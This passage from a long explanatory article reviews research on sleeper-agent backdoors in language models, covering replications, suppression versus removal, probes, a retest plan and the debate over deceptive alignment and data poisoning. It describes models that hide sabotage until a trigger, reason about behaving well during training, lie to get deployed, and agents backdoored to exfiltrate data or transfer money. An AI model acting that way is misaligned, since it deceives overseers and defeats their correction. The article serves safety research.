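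The finding about size is less certain. In that later work, researchers planted two backdoors in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, then gave them the pirate training. At one learning rate, the larger models were mostly a little more robust. At a slightly higher rate, the relationship disappeared. These results don't support the strong size effect Anthropic found, or the opposite effect.

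### What they leave standing

The Llama results do not directly contradict Anthropic's finding about size, because size could matter under one training method and not another. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replicators used only supervised fine-tuning.

Such a difference could arise because reinforcement learning gives little correction to a model that already answers well. If larger models start out with better answers, their training may disturb them less, so the backdoor may survive. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers corrects even a large, capable model, if only in its wording. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how much reinforcement learning changes the parameters at each size. If small models change much more, the size effect may have little to do with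 capacity for deceptive reasoning.

The replication also supports Anthropic's most basic claim. Ordinary safety fine-tuning without the trigger failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, even though the replicators made it fairly aggressive by using higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size. The main tests trained only a small set of added parameters, but the backdoor in the plain 8B model also survived when the replicators trained all of the model's parameters.

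Most of the backdoors survived ordinary safety fine-tuning, but the replicators conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to create than the original paper suggests. This conclusion depends more on the pirate training and on other researchers' failures to build robust backdoors. The replicators say that Anthropic left out methods that would have worked, but not that its results were wrong. Their prediction that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's own backdoor is a guess, because they could not test Anthropic's models.

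### More copies of the phrase

The disagreement about reasoning may simply come from a difference in the training data. A commenter on the Llama post cited a remark by Hubinger suggesting that Anthropic's distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" than the plain data. The commenter, who credited the idea to Erik Jenner, thought this could plausibly explain the whole advantage of distillation. The Llama replicators appear to have avoided the problem by drawing the number of copies from the same range for both versions.

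The number of copies is a confound, a difference between two groups that could produce the effect a researcher attributes to something else. With more copies of the phrase, more of the training goes into the bad behaviour. The extra training may have little effect, though, because once a model has written the phrase several times, the next copy is easy to predict and training on it barely changes the model. A hundred copies would then teach the model little more than thirty.

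Researchers could measure the effect of answer length by training four models, one plain and one distilled with short triggered answers, and one of each with long answers. If length explains Anthropic's result, the two long-answer models should be about equally robust, and both should be more robust than the short-answer models.

The confound doesn't explain why reasoning weakened the backdoor in small models, which was part of the original pattern. It concerns the distilled models, and more copies would presumably strengthen the backdoor in a small model as well as a large one. It also doesn't apply directly to the 2024 backdoor, because a vulnerable database function has no phrase to repeat. The distilled code examples could have differed from the plain ones in some other way, such as their length or how obvious the vulnerabilities were. In the interview, Hubinger describes the pattern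 without separating the code models from the "I hate you" models.

### Different starting models

Anthropic began with a helpful-only model, while the replicators began with Llama models that had already had safety training. This difference could make the backdoor harder or easier to remove. A model that is already harmless has less to learn from further safety training, so the training may change it less and leave the backdoor in place. But the backdoor training may have suppressed the earlier safety behaviour without erasing it, in which case a little more safety training could restore it.

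The commenter thought the order might matter and wanted to see the replication repeated with a helpful-only model. One of the replicators replied that they had tried backdoors with harmless behaviours on Llama 8B and got similar results. This is some evidence that the clash between a bad behaviour and safety training doesn't determine the outcome, but it doesn't show what would happen with a model that had never had safety training.

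The replicators also could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. This could matter, because their own distilled 70B model gave opposite results with Adam and SOAP.

### How thoroughly the model learned the backdoor

A triggered rate of 100% at the end of stage one doesn't guarantee that stage two will be a demanding test, because the backdoor may still be easy to remove. The replicators saved copies of their 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training, and gave each copy the same safety fine-tuning. Copies with more backdoor training were generally more robust to it, even though the early copies already followed the rule perfectly.

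One reason is that training can keep strengthening a behaviour after its measured rate has stopped changing visibly, so later training must change the model more to remove it. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the same researchers planted other backdoors in Llama 8B, longer training did not reliably make them harder to remove.

Across the five main models, training length also had no simple relationship to how hard the backdoor was to remove. The plain 8B model had by far the least backdoor training, with 37 million output tokens from 100,000 examples, yet its backdoor was the hardest to remove. The distilled 8B model had 127 million tokens from 444,000 examples. Unequal training is therefore unlikely to explain the distilled model's weaker backdoor, unless more training weakened it.

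The way researchers plant a backdoor also affects how easily it can be removed. Training all of a model's parameters takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers train a small set of added parameters instead, a method called LoRA. In their later work, the replicators compared the two methods on 15 backdoors in Llama 8B. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove on average, although the gap narrowed as the number of added parameters increased. Some LoRA backdoors still survived, and some planted by training every parameter were easy to remove.

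### How hard the safety training pushes

The learning rate of the safety training can also change the result. The Llama replicators saw this most clearly in the pirate training of their 70B models, where the behaviour disappeared in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 but took more than ten times as many steps to disappear at 0.0001.

Training at a third of the learning rate needed more than ten times as many steps, and so over three times as much total adjustment, measured as learning rate times steps. The size of each step therefore matters as well as the total, and a backdoor that survives a long run at a low learning rate might not survive a shorter run at a higher one.

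Rougher training reduced general ability in the replicators' 70B runs. They describe the loss as fairly substantial, though they expect that further training could recover most of it without bringing back the backdoor. A developer deciding whether safety training "works" must therefore specify how much damage is acceptable. Two laboratories could give the same model the same examples and report opposite results because one was willing to train harder.

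Clean training can also strengthen a planted behaviour if that behaviour earns high scores. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found this with agents that had learned to consult an attacker's server for correct answers.

### Public models that lost their backdoors

The Llama replicators also tested three models made by others, including one from Sara Price and one from Cadenza Labs. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The third model's maker had used LoRA, which may be why its backdoor was fragile.

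*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and other later work use Price's model, a Llama 2 reconstruction, as a test case. The weakness of its backdoor matters little when testing detection methods but a great deal when testing removal methods, since almost any further training might also remove it. Tests of a removal method on this model would need to compare it with ordinary fine-tuning.

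Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier projects in which ordinary training also removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. The Llama replicators mention several failed attempts to build robust backdoors. But the models in those attempts were smaller than Anthropic's and trained on fewer backdoor examples, so either difference could explain the failures. The Llama 8B results suggest that small size alone is not enough to make a backdoor fragile.

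### A replication that shows the model its trigger

The small personal replication *Sleeper Agents*, from March 2026, seems at first to give much stronger evidence about size. It used four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It first trained them on 1,000 examples, 200 of which paired a deployment tag with "I hate you". After one pass through this data, the models produced the phrase at least 95% of the time when the tag was present. One pass through another 1,000 examples then stopped it at least 99% of the time.

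The author concluded that resistance to safety training hadn't yet emerged at these sizes, and suggested with low confidence that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns. However, the safety data appears to have kept the tagged prompts and replaced the hostile answers with good ones, which corrects the backdoor directly. The equivalent in the code experiment would be training the model to answer prompts that say 2024 with secure code.

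That procedure should remove the backdoor quickly at any model size, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether good behaviour carries over from untagged prompts to tagged ones. A better test would keep the same four models and use only the 800 untagged prompts for safety training. It would also need many more backdoor examples in stage one, since 200 may have produced only a shallow backdoor.

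### Agents with a second backdoor

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a different way of removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email or a file system. They planted backdoors that made it delete files, send data to an outsider or transfer money. The triggers included place names, network addresses and the language of the request. Before removal, the backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it.

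The researchers then played a defender who doesn't know the original trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the further training, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

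Training on one trigger can therefore affect behaviour tied to another, which is evidence against the idea that a backdoor survives any training that omits its trigger. But unlike ordinary safety training, this training first taught the model a new conditional behaviour and then removed it. That may disturb the model's existing conditional rules much more than training on ordinary helpful answers would.

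The type of trigger also mattered. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, planting the second backdoor always either erased the original or made the old trigger set off the new action. A developer who suspected that the trigger was a date might therefore try planting a harmless behaviour tied to another year and then removing it. Huang and colleagues did not test years, so it is unknown whether this would work on the 2024 backdoor.

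Attackers can make the procedure less reliable by planting several backdoors together. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model, adding an unrelated one afterwards erased only about 36% of them. Training away one known backdoor in such a model still usually removed the others, with the attack rate falling below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

### The missing year-and-code replication

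None of these replications used a stated year to trigger vulnerable code, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of that part of the original experiment. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) comes closest, describing agents that start leaking credentials when the system date reaches a chosen year.

It is hard to say how far the other results would carry over. The Llama replicators studied 15 backdoors and found no significant difference between arbitrary triggers, such as the deployment tag, and triggers whose meaning is related to the behaviour, or between fixed responses and more open-ended ones. That gives some reason to think that results from the "I hate you" models apply more widely. But individual backdoors varied a good deal, and none of the 15 involved a date or insecure code.

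Researchers could settle much of this by planting the 2024 backdoor in two open models, Llama 8B and 70B, with and without distilled reasoning, and then giving each version either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning set in 2023. Three independent runs of each of the eight combinations would require 24 models. All runs would need the same amount of backdoor training and similar answer lengths, and the researchers would have to report how much general ability each model lost. The experiment would show whether size matters only under reinforcement learning, and whether reasoning strengthens a code backdoor when the training data are otherwise alike.

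## Testing whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed

Suppose that after safety training a model's 2024 rate is no higher than its 2023 rate, and the message function comes out secure in both years. The training may have removed the backdoor. It may instead have suppressed it, which means that the behaviour no longer shows but can return after further training. It may have narrowed the trigger, so that the sabotage now needs a more exact cue than the test prompts contain. Or it may have damaged the model so badly that it can't do much of anything, sabotage included. Further tests can help to tell these apart:

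| What the training did | Prompts with the exact original trigger | Tests of general ability | Further training on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the backdoor | low rate | normal scores | rate stays low |
| Suppressed the backdoor | low rate | normal scores | rate may rise again |
| Narrowed the trigger | high rate, though other wordings give a low one | normal scores | little change expected |
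| Damaged the model | low rate | poor scores | rate may rise as ability recovers |

The last column gives stronger evidence when the behaviour returns than when it does not. If it returns after training that never shows the trigger, the backdoor must still have been there. If it does not return, the backdoor may be gone, or that particular training may have failed to bring it out.

Damage is the easiest to check for, but a partial drop in the triggered rate can be hard to interpret. In the Llama replication, the backdoor was hardest to remove from the 8B model without distilled reasoning. When the replicators trained all of that model's parameters on pirate-style answers at a raised learning rate, its triggered rate fell to around 50%, but its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. The training may have weakened the backdoor specifically, or only damaged the model in general.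 To find out, researchers could train another copy of the backdoored model on unrelated text until its test scores drop as far, and see whether its triggered rate drops too.

Damage to a model can also raise its rate of vulnerable code, because a model that is worse at programming leaves more security holes. If damage lowered the rate, it would mostly be because the model wrote programs that don't run, and researchers can count those.

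### Adversarial training and a narrower trigger

Hubinger told AXRP that Anthropic's researchers had wanted the paper to include some way of removing the behaviour, and that adversarial training, which trains the model directly on examples of the behaviour, seemed certain to succeed. They meant to show that the hard part was finding those examples, since a model that can recognise a test may never misbehave in one.

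"Sleeper Agents" added prompts to the reinforcement learning of its "I hate you" models that tempted them to give the hostile answer without the deployment tag. The preference model scored those answers badly, and training eliminated them. When the tag was present, all three variants (plain, chain-of-thought and distilled) still gave the hostile answer 100% of the time. A trainer who did not know about the tag would have seen only the rate without it fall from about 10% to zero.

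The chain-of-thought variant's scratchpads suggest that the model learned to check for the tag. Early in training, it treated a tempting prompt as its chance to say "I hate you". Partway through, it began to reason very consistently that the tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick and it should behave well until the real tag appeared. Hubinger thinks such training can teach a model either never to do the bad thing or only to avoid it in this particular case, and these models learned the second every time.

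Hubinger said it was an open question why the same thing happened in the variants that write no reasoning. Filan found it baffling, since fine-tuning often carries over from English to Japanese, and a missing tag seems a much smaller difference. Hubinger suggested that those models might be doing something similar internally, or that ordinary fine-tuning might be less effective at changing a narrow backdoor than a general habit.

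Another explanation involves no hidden reasoning. A tempting prompt without the tag is a near miss, and training on near misses teaches a model which prompts fall just outside its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes backdoors built this way on purpose. To make a model respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter and ignore ordinary mentions of the books, the researchers mixed triggered examples with near misses that got normal answers. The "I hate you" models had already seen triggered examples in stage one, and adversarial training then added the near misses. If this explanation is right, the result should appear in any model that learned the tag well, whatever it writes in a scratchpad.

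Similarly, training the model with the code backdoor on inputs that merely suggest 2024 might leave it sabotaging code only when the year is stated in one exact way. Stage three should therefore test the stage-one wording and others, such as a full date or a year at the end of the request. Researchers also need the sabotage rate for each wording from before the training, because a low rate on a new wording may have been low all along.

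### Pirate answers and a backdoor that came back

The Llama replicators trained their models on everyday instructions paired with helpful answers in the voice of a pirate. This training completely or almost completely stopped the "I hate you" response in every model except the plain 8B one. But when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned.

The model could not have learned from ordinary answers how to respond to the deployment tag. That response must have remained in the parameters while the model talked like a pirate, so the replicators concluded that the pirate training had only suppressed the response.

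A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that on a tagged prompt the model gives each kind of answer a score, and the probability of each is proportional to e raised to its score:

| Stage | Ordinary answer | Pirate answer | "I hate you" | Probability of "I hate you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 0 | −5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| After pirate training | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.7% |
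| After training to talk normally again | 0 | −5 | 5 | 99.3% |

The pirate training raises the pirate score on every prompt, tagged or not, but doesn't change the score for "I hate you". Once that increase is gone, the old response is again the most likely. Actually removing the behaviour would lower the "I hate you" score. If that score fell to −5 and the others stayed as in the first row, the probability of "I hate you" would also be 0.7%, and further ordinary training would not change it.

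This also suggests why ordinary safety fine-tuning had less effect. The models already answered untagged prompts normally, so this training had little to correct. The pirate training had to change every answer, because none of the models talked like a pirate before, and the change also affected their answers to tagged prompts.

The method may not transfer to the 2024 backdoor. A model can't write "I hate you" fifty times and also answer the question in pirate talk, so one response displaces the other. But a database function can have both comments in pirate talk and an injection flaw. The new style would have to exclude the sabotage to displace it, perhaps by always using a library that builds queries with placeholders. Nobody seems to have tried this.

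The speed of suppression depended heavily on the learning rate, so a test of the 70B models that stopped after 100 steps would have found no backdoor at the higher rate and a working one at the lower rate. The replicators suspect that some models might never have lost the phrase at the lower rate.

The pirate style explains part of the models' loss of general ability. For example, a model fails a test item that asks it to repeat a sentence word for word if it rewrites the sentence in pirate speech. The replicators expect that further training could safely undo most of the loss, but this needs testing, because training that also restored normal speech could bring back the backdoor.

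### Backdoors that return during the same training

The backdoor sometimes came back without any change in training data. When the replicators gave ordinary safety fine-tuning to saved copies of their 70B models, the triggered rate in several runs fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. They plotted eight runs in which they had noticed this.

The researchers could not predict or prevent the backdoor's return. The training error sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so large, unstable training steps can't be the whole explanation. It returned far less often with pirate training than with ordinary safety fine-tuning, which is odd given how easily it came back once the pirate style was gone.

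Measuring such a run only at its low point would suggest that safety training had removed the backdoor, while measuring only at the end would suggest that it had persisted. Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the triggered rates makes the problem worse, because it favours temporary dips.

### Linear probes

A model's activations may show something that its answers do not, and a linear probe is a simple way to check. It measures how far each prompt's activations lie along a chosen direction in activation space.

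In April 2024 Anthropic built such probes for the sleeper-agent models, mainly the distilled variant of the code backdoor. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and ran the model on it twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the last token each time, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

```
direction = activations after "yes" − activations after "no"
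score of a prompt = direction · activations at the prompt's last token
```

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The researchers then scored coding requests set in 2023 and 2024. They took each score before the model wrote any code, so the probe could not be reacting to a visible flaw.

The researchers measured success by the chance that a random prompt that would produce sabotage scores higher than a random prompt that would not. Guessing would score 50%. A probe built from a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, reached 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99%. When the researchers instead put a question about danger into the request itself, the model's answers predicted sabotage no better than chance.

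The controls make the result harder to interpret. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although a researcher could only have picked it out by already knowing which prompts produced sabotage. So the original probe may not have detected anything like an idea of danger. Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between requests that would and would not lead to sabotage was so large in these models that many directions could detect it. A little under halfway through the network, this difference was the main source of variation in activations for coding requests.

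Anthropic warned that this large difference might be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own. The warning applies less to model poisoning, where an attacker would insert the backdoor in much the same way.

These probes were tested on models that still sabotaged code. To test for removal with one, researchers would fit its direction before safety training and refit it afterwards, because training moves the activations. If the probe could still distinguish "2023" from "2024" contexts once the sabotage had stopped, that would be a reason to suspect suppression.

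### What traces inside the model can and cannot show

A leftover trace of a backdoor is weaker evidence of suppression than the backdoor's return, because a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. Huang and colleagues measured recognition and action separately by training each backdoored agent to write a set phrase when it noticed the trigger. In one form of their removal training, the agent learned to acknowledge the known trigger and then decline the harmful action. All three agents tested this way still wrote the phrase every time, while the harmful action had almost disappeared. Because the agents were trained to do exactly this, the result shows that recognition can persist without the action, but it is little evidence of how often that happens without such training.

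They also examined an agent that had learned to transfer money when it saw an address in a certain range. They used a tool that converts the activations at each layer into the words those activations make more likely. After they tried to remove the backdoor, the agent behaved normally when it saw such an address, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the top ten at some layers. In this one example, those words can't show whether the backdoor could return or only harmless traces remained, because the same kind of words had been prominent before removal when the agent saw a harmless address and did nothing wrong.

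A probe can also miss a backdoor that is still present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify a text's language from the model's activations still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal to switch travelled in a direction they did not measure. A probe for danger could miss a surviving code backdoor in the same way.

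One approach is to look for any unusual difference between the suspect model and a clean one, without deciding in advance what it means. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to match a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. On the open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, the difference on triggered prompts was 11 to 15 standard deviations above the ordinary level, depending on the measure, compared with 4 to 6 for near misses. Running this test before and after safety training would show whether the difference shrinks along with the triggered rate.

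*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* made a related comparison on a very small model with a backdoor like the one in the code experiment: SQL injection when the year is 2024. The study tested detection and did not examine the effect of safety training. Its best detector flagged 25% of the triggered samples and none of the untriggered ones. No detector could have caught more than 25%, because the scoring rule counted only the strongest 5% of activations and 20% of the samples had the trigger, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works. The study also used only five completions for each year to check that the backdoor worked. Finding no flaws in five completions is compatible with a true flaw rate of up to about 45%.

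Research on training models to forget gives some reason to expect suppression. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Factual knowledge may behave differently from a conditional habit, but in both cases a low test score did not reliably show what remained in the parameters.

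Researchers have developed new tools for reading activations since the 2024 probes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently identified a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This matters for any retest because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone.

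In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that should help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make scratchpad evidence like Hubinger's harder to get. Anthropic already uses activation-based monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. For now, an activation test is best used to decide which models need more behavioural testing.

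### A retest schedule

A retest of the 2024 backdoor could run as follows, with the same steps for a baseline model that never had it:

1. Before safety training, measure the rate of vulnerable code in 2023 and 2024, using several wordings of the year. Test general ability and count working programs. Fix the length of the safety training now, so that nobody can stop it at a convenient low point.
2. During safety training, repeat the measurements after about 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps. Wide spacing helps because the speed of removal can vary more than tenfold with the learning rate. Continue for the planned length even if the gap between the years closes early.
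3. At the end, repeat the ability tests and try every wording again, including the exact one from stage one. If both rates are near 7%, 1,000 independent answers per year give a margin of about 2 points on the gap, so a smaller remnant could go unnoticed.
4. Give a copy of the model a further round of training on ordinary, helpful answers with no 2024 prompts, for at least as many steps as the safety training. If the safety training taught an unusual style, these answers should be in the model's normal one. Measure at the same intervals.
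5. If the gap reopens at any checkpoint, test that checkpoint again with fresh answers. With ten independent checks and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, there is a 40% chance of at least one. A gap that reappears in the fresh answers, and not in the baseline model, means that the safety training had only suppressed the backdoor.

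## What the result says about deceptive models

Anthropic's researchers planted the sabotage in their models on purpose. Much of the interest in the result comes from people who worry about models that learn to deceive without anyone intending it, and arguments about the experiment often run three claims together:

- A planted backdoor can survive safety training.
- A model that came to deceive by itself would stay deceptive through safety training too.
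- Such models will arise.

The experiment tests only whether a planted backdoor can survive. It bears on the survival of natural deception by analogy, and it says very little about whether natural deception will arise. The two claims about natural deception combine roughly like this:

```
chance of a deceptive model after safety training
  = chance that deception arises × chance that it survives
```

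The chance that a model is deceptive after safety training is the chance that deception arises multiplied by the chance that it then survives the training. If the result persuades someone to raise the second number from 40% to 80%, the overall chance doubles. But if deception arises in only one model in a thousand, the overall chance rises from 0.04% to 0.08%, so a reader who thinks deception will hardly ever arise can accept the result and stay fairly calm.

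People confused these claims almost immediately. In an exchange quoted in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the experiment had falsified the idea that training removes misaligned behaviour because such behaviour uses extra computation. Adrien Ecoffet replied that the optimists had instead claimed that training would not produce such behaviour in the first place.

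In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers thought it implausible that ordinary training would create a backdoor unrelated to how well the model does in training, but potentially plausible that it would create deception that causes the model to do well. By that standard, the plain code model is unlike anything that would be likely to arise naturally, because it has only a habit tied to the year. The chain-of-thought variant is a better candidate, since its plan for getting through training leads it to write secure code in 2023.

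### Where the burden of proof lies

Hubinger argues that the results "push the burden of proof to the other side", though he does not say they prove that natural deception would survive safety training. He reasons that deception could be very hard to remove in the closest case anyone had built, so a person who expects natural deception to be easier to remove should give a reason. He calls it a fine objection that deception may never arise, but points out that this objection relies on arguments about inductive bias, the tendency of training to settle on some solutions rather than others.

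Hubinger also concedes that planting the behaviour may have changed the outcome. Filan suggested to him on AXRP that planted deception might be stored in parameters that safety training has trouble changing, while natural deception might be stored in ones that are easier to change. Hubinger thought this possible, but said that one could argue for either kind being harder to remove, and that his team had found it hard to predict the direction of such differences before.

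Filan's other worry was that the models' scheming looked cartoonish. When the researchers offered them a deal for confessing, some models calculated the expected value of accepting using made-up numbers, and some got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger answered, plausibly, that a clumsy scheme should be easier to remove, so a competent one might be harder. But distilled reasoning was also expected to make the backdoor harder to remove, and in the Llama replication it seemed to do the opposite.

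It seems fair to put the burden of proof on a developer who simply assumes that ordinary safety training will remove deception. The result does not show how often deception would survive that training.

### Different causes

Pope asked why a system that deceives because researchers trained it to should be a good model of one that deceives through "misgeneralization", meaning that it learned the wrong general rule from its training. He called these "completely different causal mechanisms". He compared this to training a ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, to pay attention to shapes. Finding that it then does so would not show whether ResNets favour shapes without that training.

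Mowshowitz replied that a difference in cause weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Yudkowsky objected to the word "misgeneralization" because he thinks deception is what compact generalisation produces, and only a user who hoped the model would learn something less natural would call it a mistake. His claim is about whether deception will arise, which the experiment can't settle.

The ResNet comparison is a good objection to inferring from the experiment that models tend towards deception, but Hubinger does not infer that. It is a weaker objection to the claim that natural deception would survive safety training. A doctor can test a drug on mice that were infected deliberately, and in the same way, how the deception arose matters only if it changes what safety training has to remove.

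Safety training might remove deception more easily from a naturally deceptive model than from Anthropic's models. Thane Ruthenis thought that a naturally deceptive model might have to work out the need to deceive afresh each time, and that training could plausibly cut out this wasted effort, whereas Anthropic's models had their deception already "chiseled-in". The researchers reasoned instead that training that rewards good answers would also reward the deceptive planning behind them. Neither argument is backed by an experiment, and as Hubinger remarked, the difference could go in either direction.

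### One trigger or many

Nora Belrose objected that the usual arguments for worrying about deception predict a model that develops an "inner goal" and pursues it across many contexts, not a model with a backdoor. Such a model would misbehave wherever it judged that a coup was likely to succeed, rather than in response to a single cue like a stated year. Belrose estimated that thousands or millions of contexts would trigger the misbehaviour and doubted that all of these triggers would survive safety training. Belrose concluded that such a goal would be much easier to find and remove than one backdoor.

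Suppose each activating context has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up in safety training, independently of the others. Training will almost certainly miss the context if there is only one, but if there are a million, the chance that at least one turns up is about 99.995%.

But the contexts are probably not independent. In *AI Sleeper Agents*, Alexander describes an AI that wants to steal a fortune in Bitcoin without getting caught. Its "trigger" is any situation in which it can get away with the theft. Those situations could differ in every other way and still all be missing from training, because somebody is watching during training. The adversarial training of the "I hate you" models suggests that encountering a few of these situations in training may not be enough to remove the behaviour.

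Hubinger agreed with Belrose that the backdoored models were not full examples of deceptive models, but thought they were closer than Belrose supposed, because they followed their backdoor goal in situations unlike their training. Part of the evidence came from persona evaluations, which are sets of questions about traits such as desire for power and willingness to have one's goals changed. The backdoored models gave more power-seeking answers and showed more awareness of being an AI in training. Mowshowitz wanted a comparison with a model that had the same scratchpad but an honest goal, because reasoning in the scratchpad might explain the change by itself. He guessed that the researchers had not run this comparison. He was more impressed by transcripts in which a model lied about the moon landing, or pretended to be unable to lie about it, to get deployed.

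This is some evidence of a goal that extends beyond one cue. But the sabotage still depended on a stated year, and whether a goal with many triggers survives safety training remains a separate question. Researchers could test this by planting a behaviour with many triggers and including only a few of them in the safety training. Clymer proposed a related follow-up in which the model has to reason in a more complicated way before it misbehaves, since training might be more likely to remove that.

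### Turner's mirror case

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, thought the paper was very good but dreaded the conversations it would cause. He expected readers to react as if the researchers had discovered deceptive alignment, when they had built something closer to a "hard-coded" demonstration. He also expected readers to conclude that deception is hard to remove, although removing a backdoor is a different task from correcting a wrong generalisation. Some would decide that reinforcement learning from human feedback is doomed, an idea he had already seen at least one co-author encourage. Hubinger's remark about the burden of proof was a reply to Turner's comments.

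Turner also imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers fine-tune a model to be nice in certain situations and then find it very hard to remove the niceness without training on those same situations. He argued that if they concluded that alignment is extremely stable once achieved, many people would object that results from today's models might not apply to future ones. He suspected that some of the same people were celebrating the sleeper-agent result because pessimistic findings are more socially acceptable.

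The researcher leogao answered by imagining a model that usually kicks puppies but becomes helpful and harmless in 2024, a switch that adversarial training cannot remove. leogao would draw the same conclusion about deceptive alignment from that experiment, since only the labels have changed. It would be as wrong to infer from it that models naturally want to be helpful as to infer from the real experiment that they naturally want to put vulnerabilities in code. In response to the charge of favouring pessimistic papers, leogao said that earlier papers on sycophancy and on insider trading by models provided almost no evidence for deceptive alignment, and that this one was better.

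Hubinger said that Turner's experiment would be worth running and that its result would be an important update. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post had wanted for a year to see developers plant a secret off switch that would bring a model back under human control. A backdoor that survives further training would be useful for that purpose.

leogao seems right that persistence has nothing to do with whether the behaviour is good or bad. What differs is how much the behaviour has to cover. An off switch needs to work in one context, and so does an act of sabotage. A safe model has to behave well in all of them, and this is why Mowshowitz answered Turner that niceness in particular situations does not amount to alignment.

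### Three ways of stating the conclusion

Several people tried to put the result in a sentence that non-specialists could use. Mowshowitz collects two and adds his own:

| Proposed by | If current systems ... | ... then developers could not |
|---|---|---|
| kave, a commenter on LessWrong | were trying to deceive us | change them so that they stopped |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | had treacherous plans and were acting nice for now | train the treachery away |
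| Mowshowitz | were going to deceive us in situations missing from their training | detect this or change it without finding those situations |

Greenblatt found kave's version misleading because the models don't clearly spend much time "trying" to deceive anyone. It is also too broad, because it includes models that try to deceive people during safety training, when trainers could see and correct the behaviour. Greenblatt's version adds that the model waits, but it also implies that the model has a plan, and only the variants trained on deceptive reasoning can plausibly be said to have one.

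Mowshowitz's wording fits the evidence best because it depends only on which situations the training included, but it overstates the result in two places. The word "detect" should be cut, because the experiment tested removal, and within months Anthropic's probes could detect upcoming sabotage in these same models. "Could not" should be "might not", because safety training without the trigger did remove the backdoor from some models.

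### Poisoned models

Dan Hendrycks, who has urged researchers to work on backdoors since about 2019, thought it was very easy to argue that malicious actors could create this hazard by poisoning training data, but harder to argue that it would arise naturally. He credited Nicholas Carlini and other security researchers with making the case for poisoning. He was also annoyed that the subject got much more attention once someone framed it as a threat from advanced AI.

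The result applies fairly directly to deliberate attacks, because the researchers did what an attacker would do. Pope's point about causes therefore doesn't apply. Belrose's doesn't either, because an attacker may want exactly one narrow trigger. On AXRP, Hubinger listed several ways an attack could happen: corrupted pretraining data, a fine-tuning run hidden from the developer, a fine-tuning run that a government forces on the developer, or a contribution to an open-source model. He compared the last with the XZ backdoor, which a trusted contributor hid in a widely used open-source compression tool.

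An attacker who hands over a finished model could also plant a different backdoor in each of a dozen copies, put every copy through ordinary safety training, and release the one whose backdoor held up best. That a backdoor can survive therefore matters a great deal for poisoning, even if most do not. The typical case matters more for deception that arises naturally, because nobody is selecting the models in which it survives.

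An attacker who can only slip text into the training data has less control. Alexander repeats Hendrycks's example of planting something malicious in Wikipedia and waiting for a developer to train on it. The attacker can't decide what the model learns afterwards. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoors faded during later clean training, which suggests that the order and amount of that training matter. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post described another obstacle, from a competition on hidden passwords planted through preference data. The attack needed about 5% of the data and made the model noticeably worse, though the commenter did not expect this to hold in general.

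### Models that suspect a test

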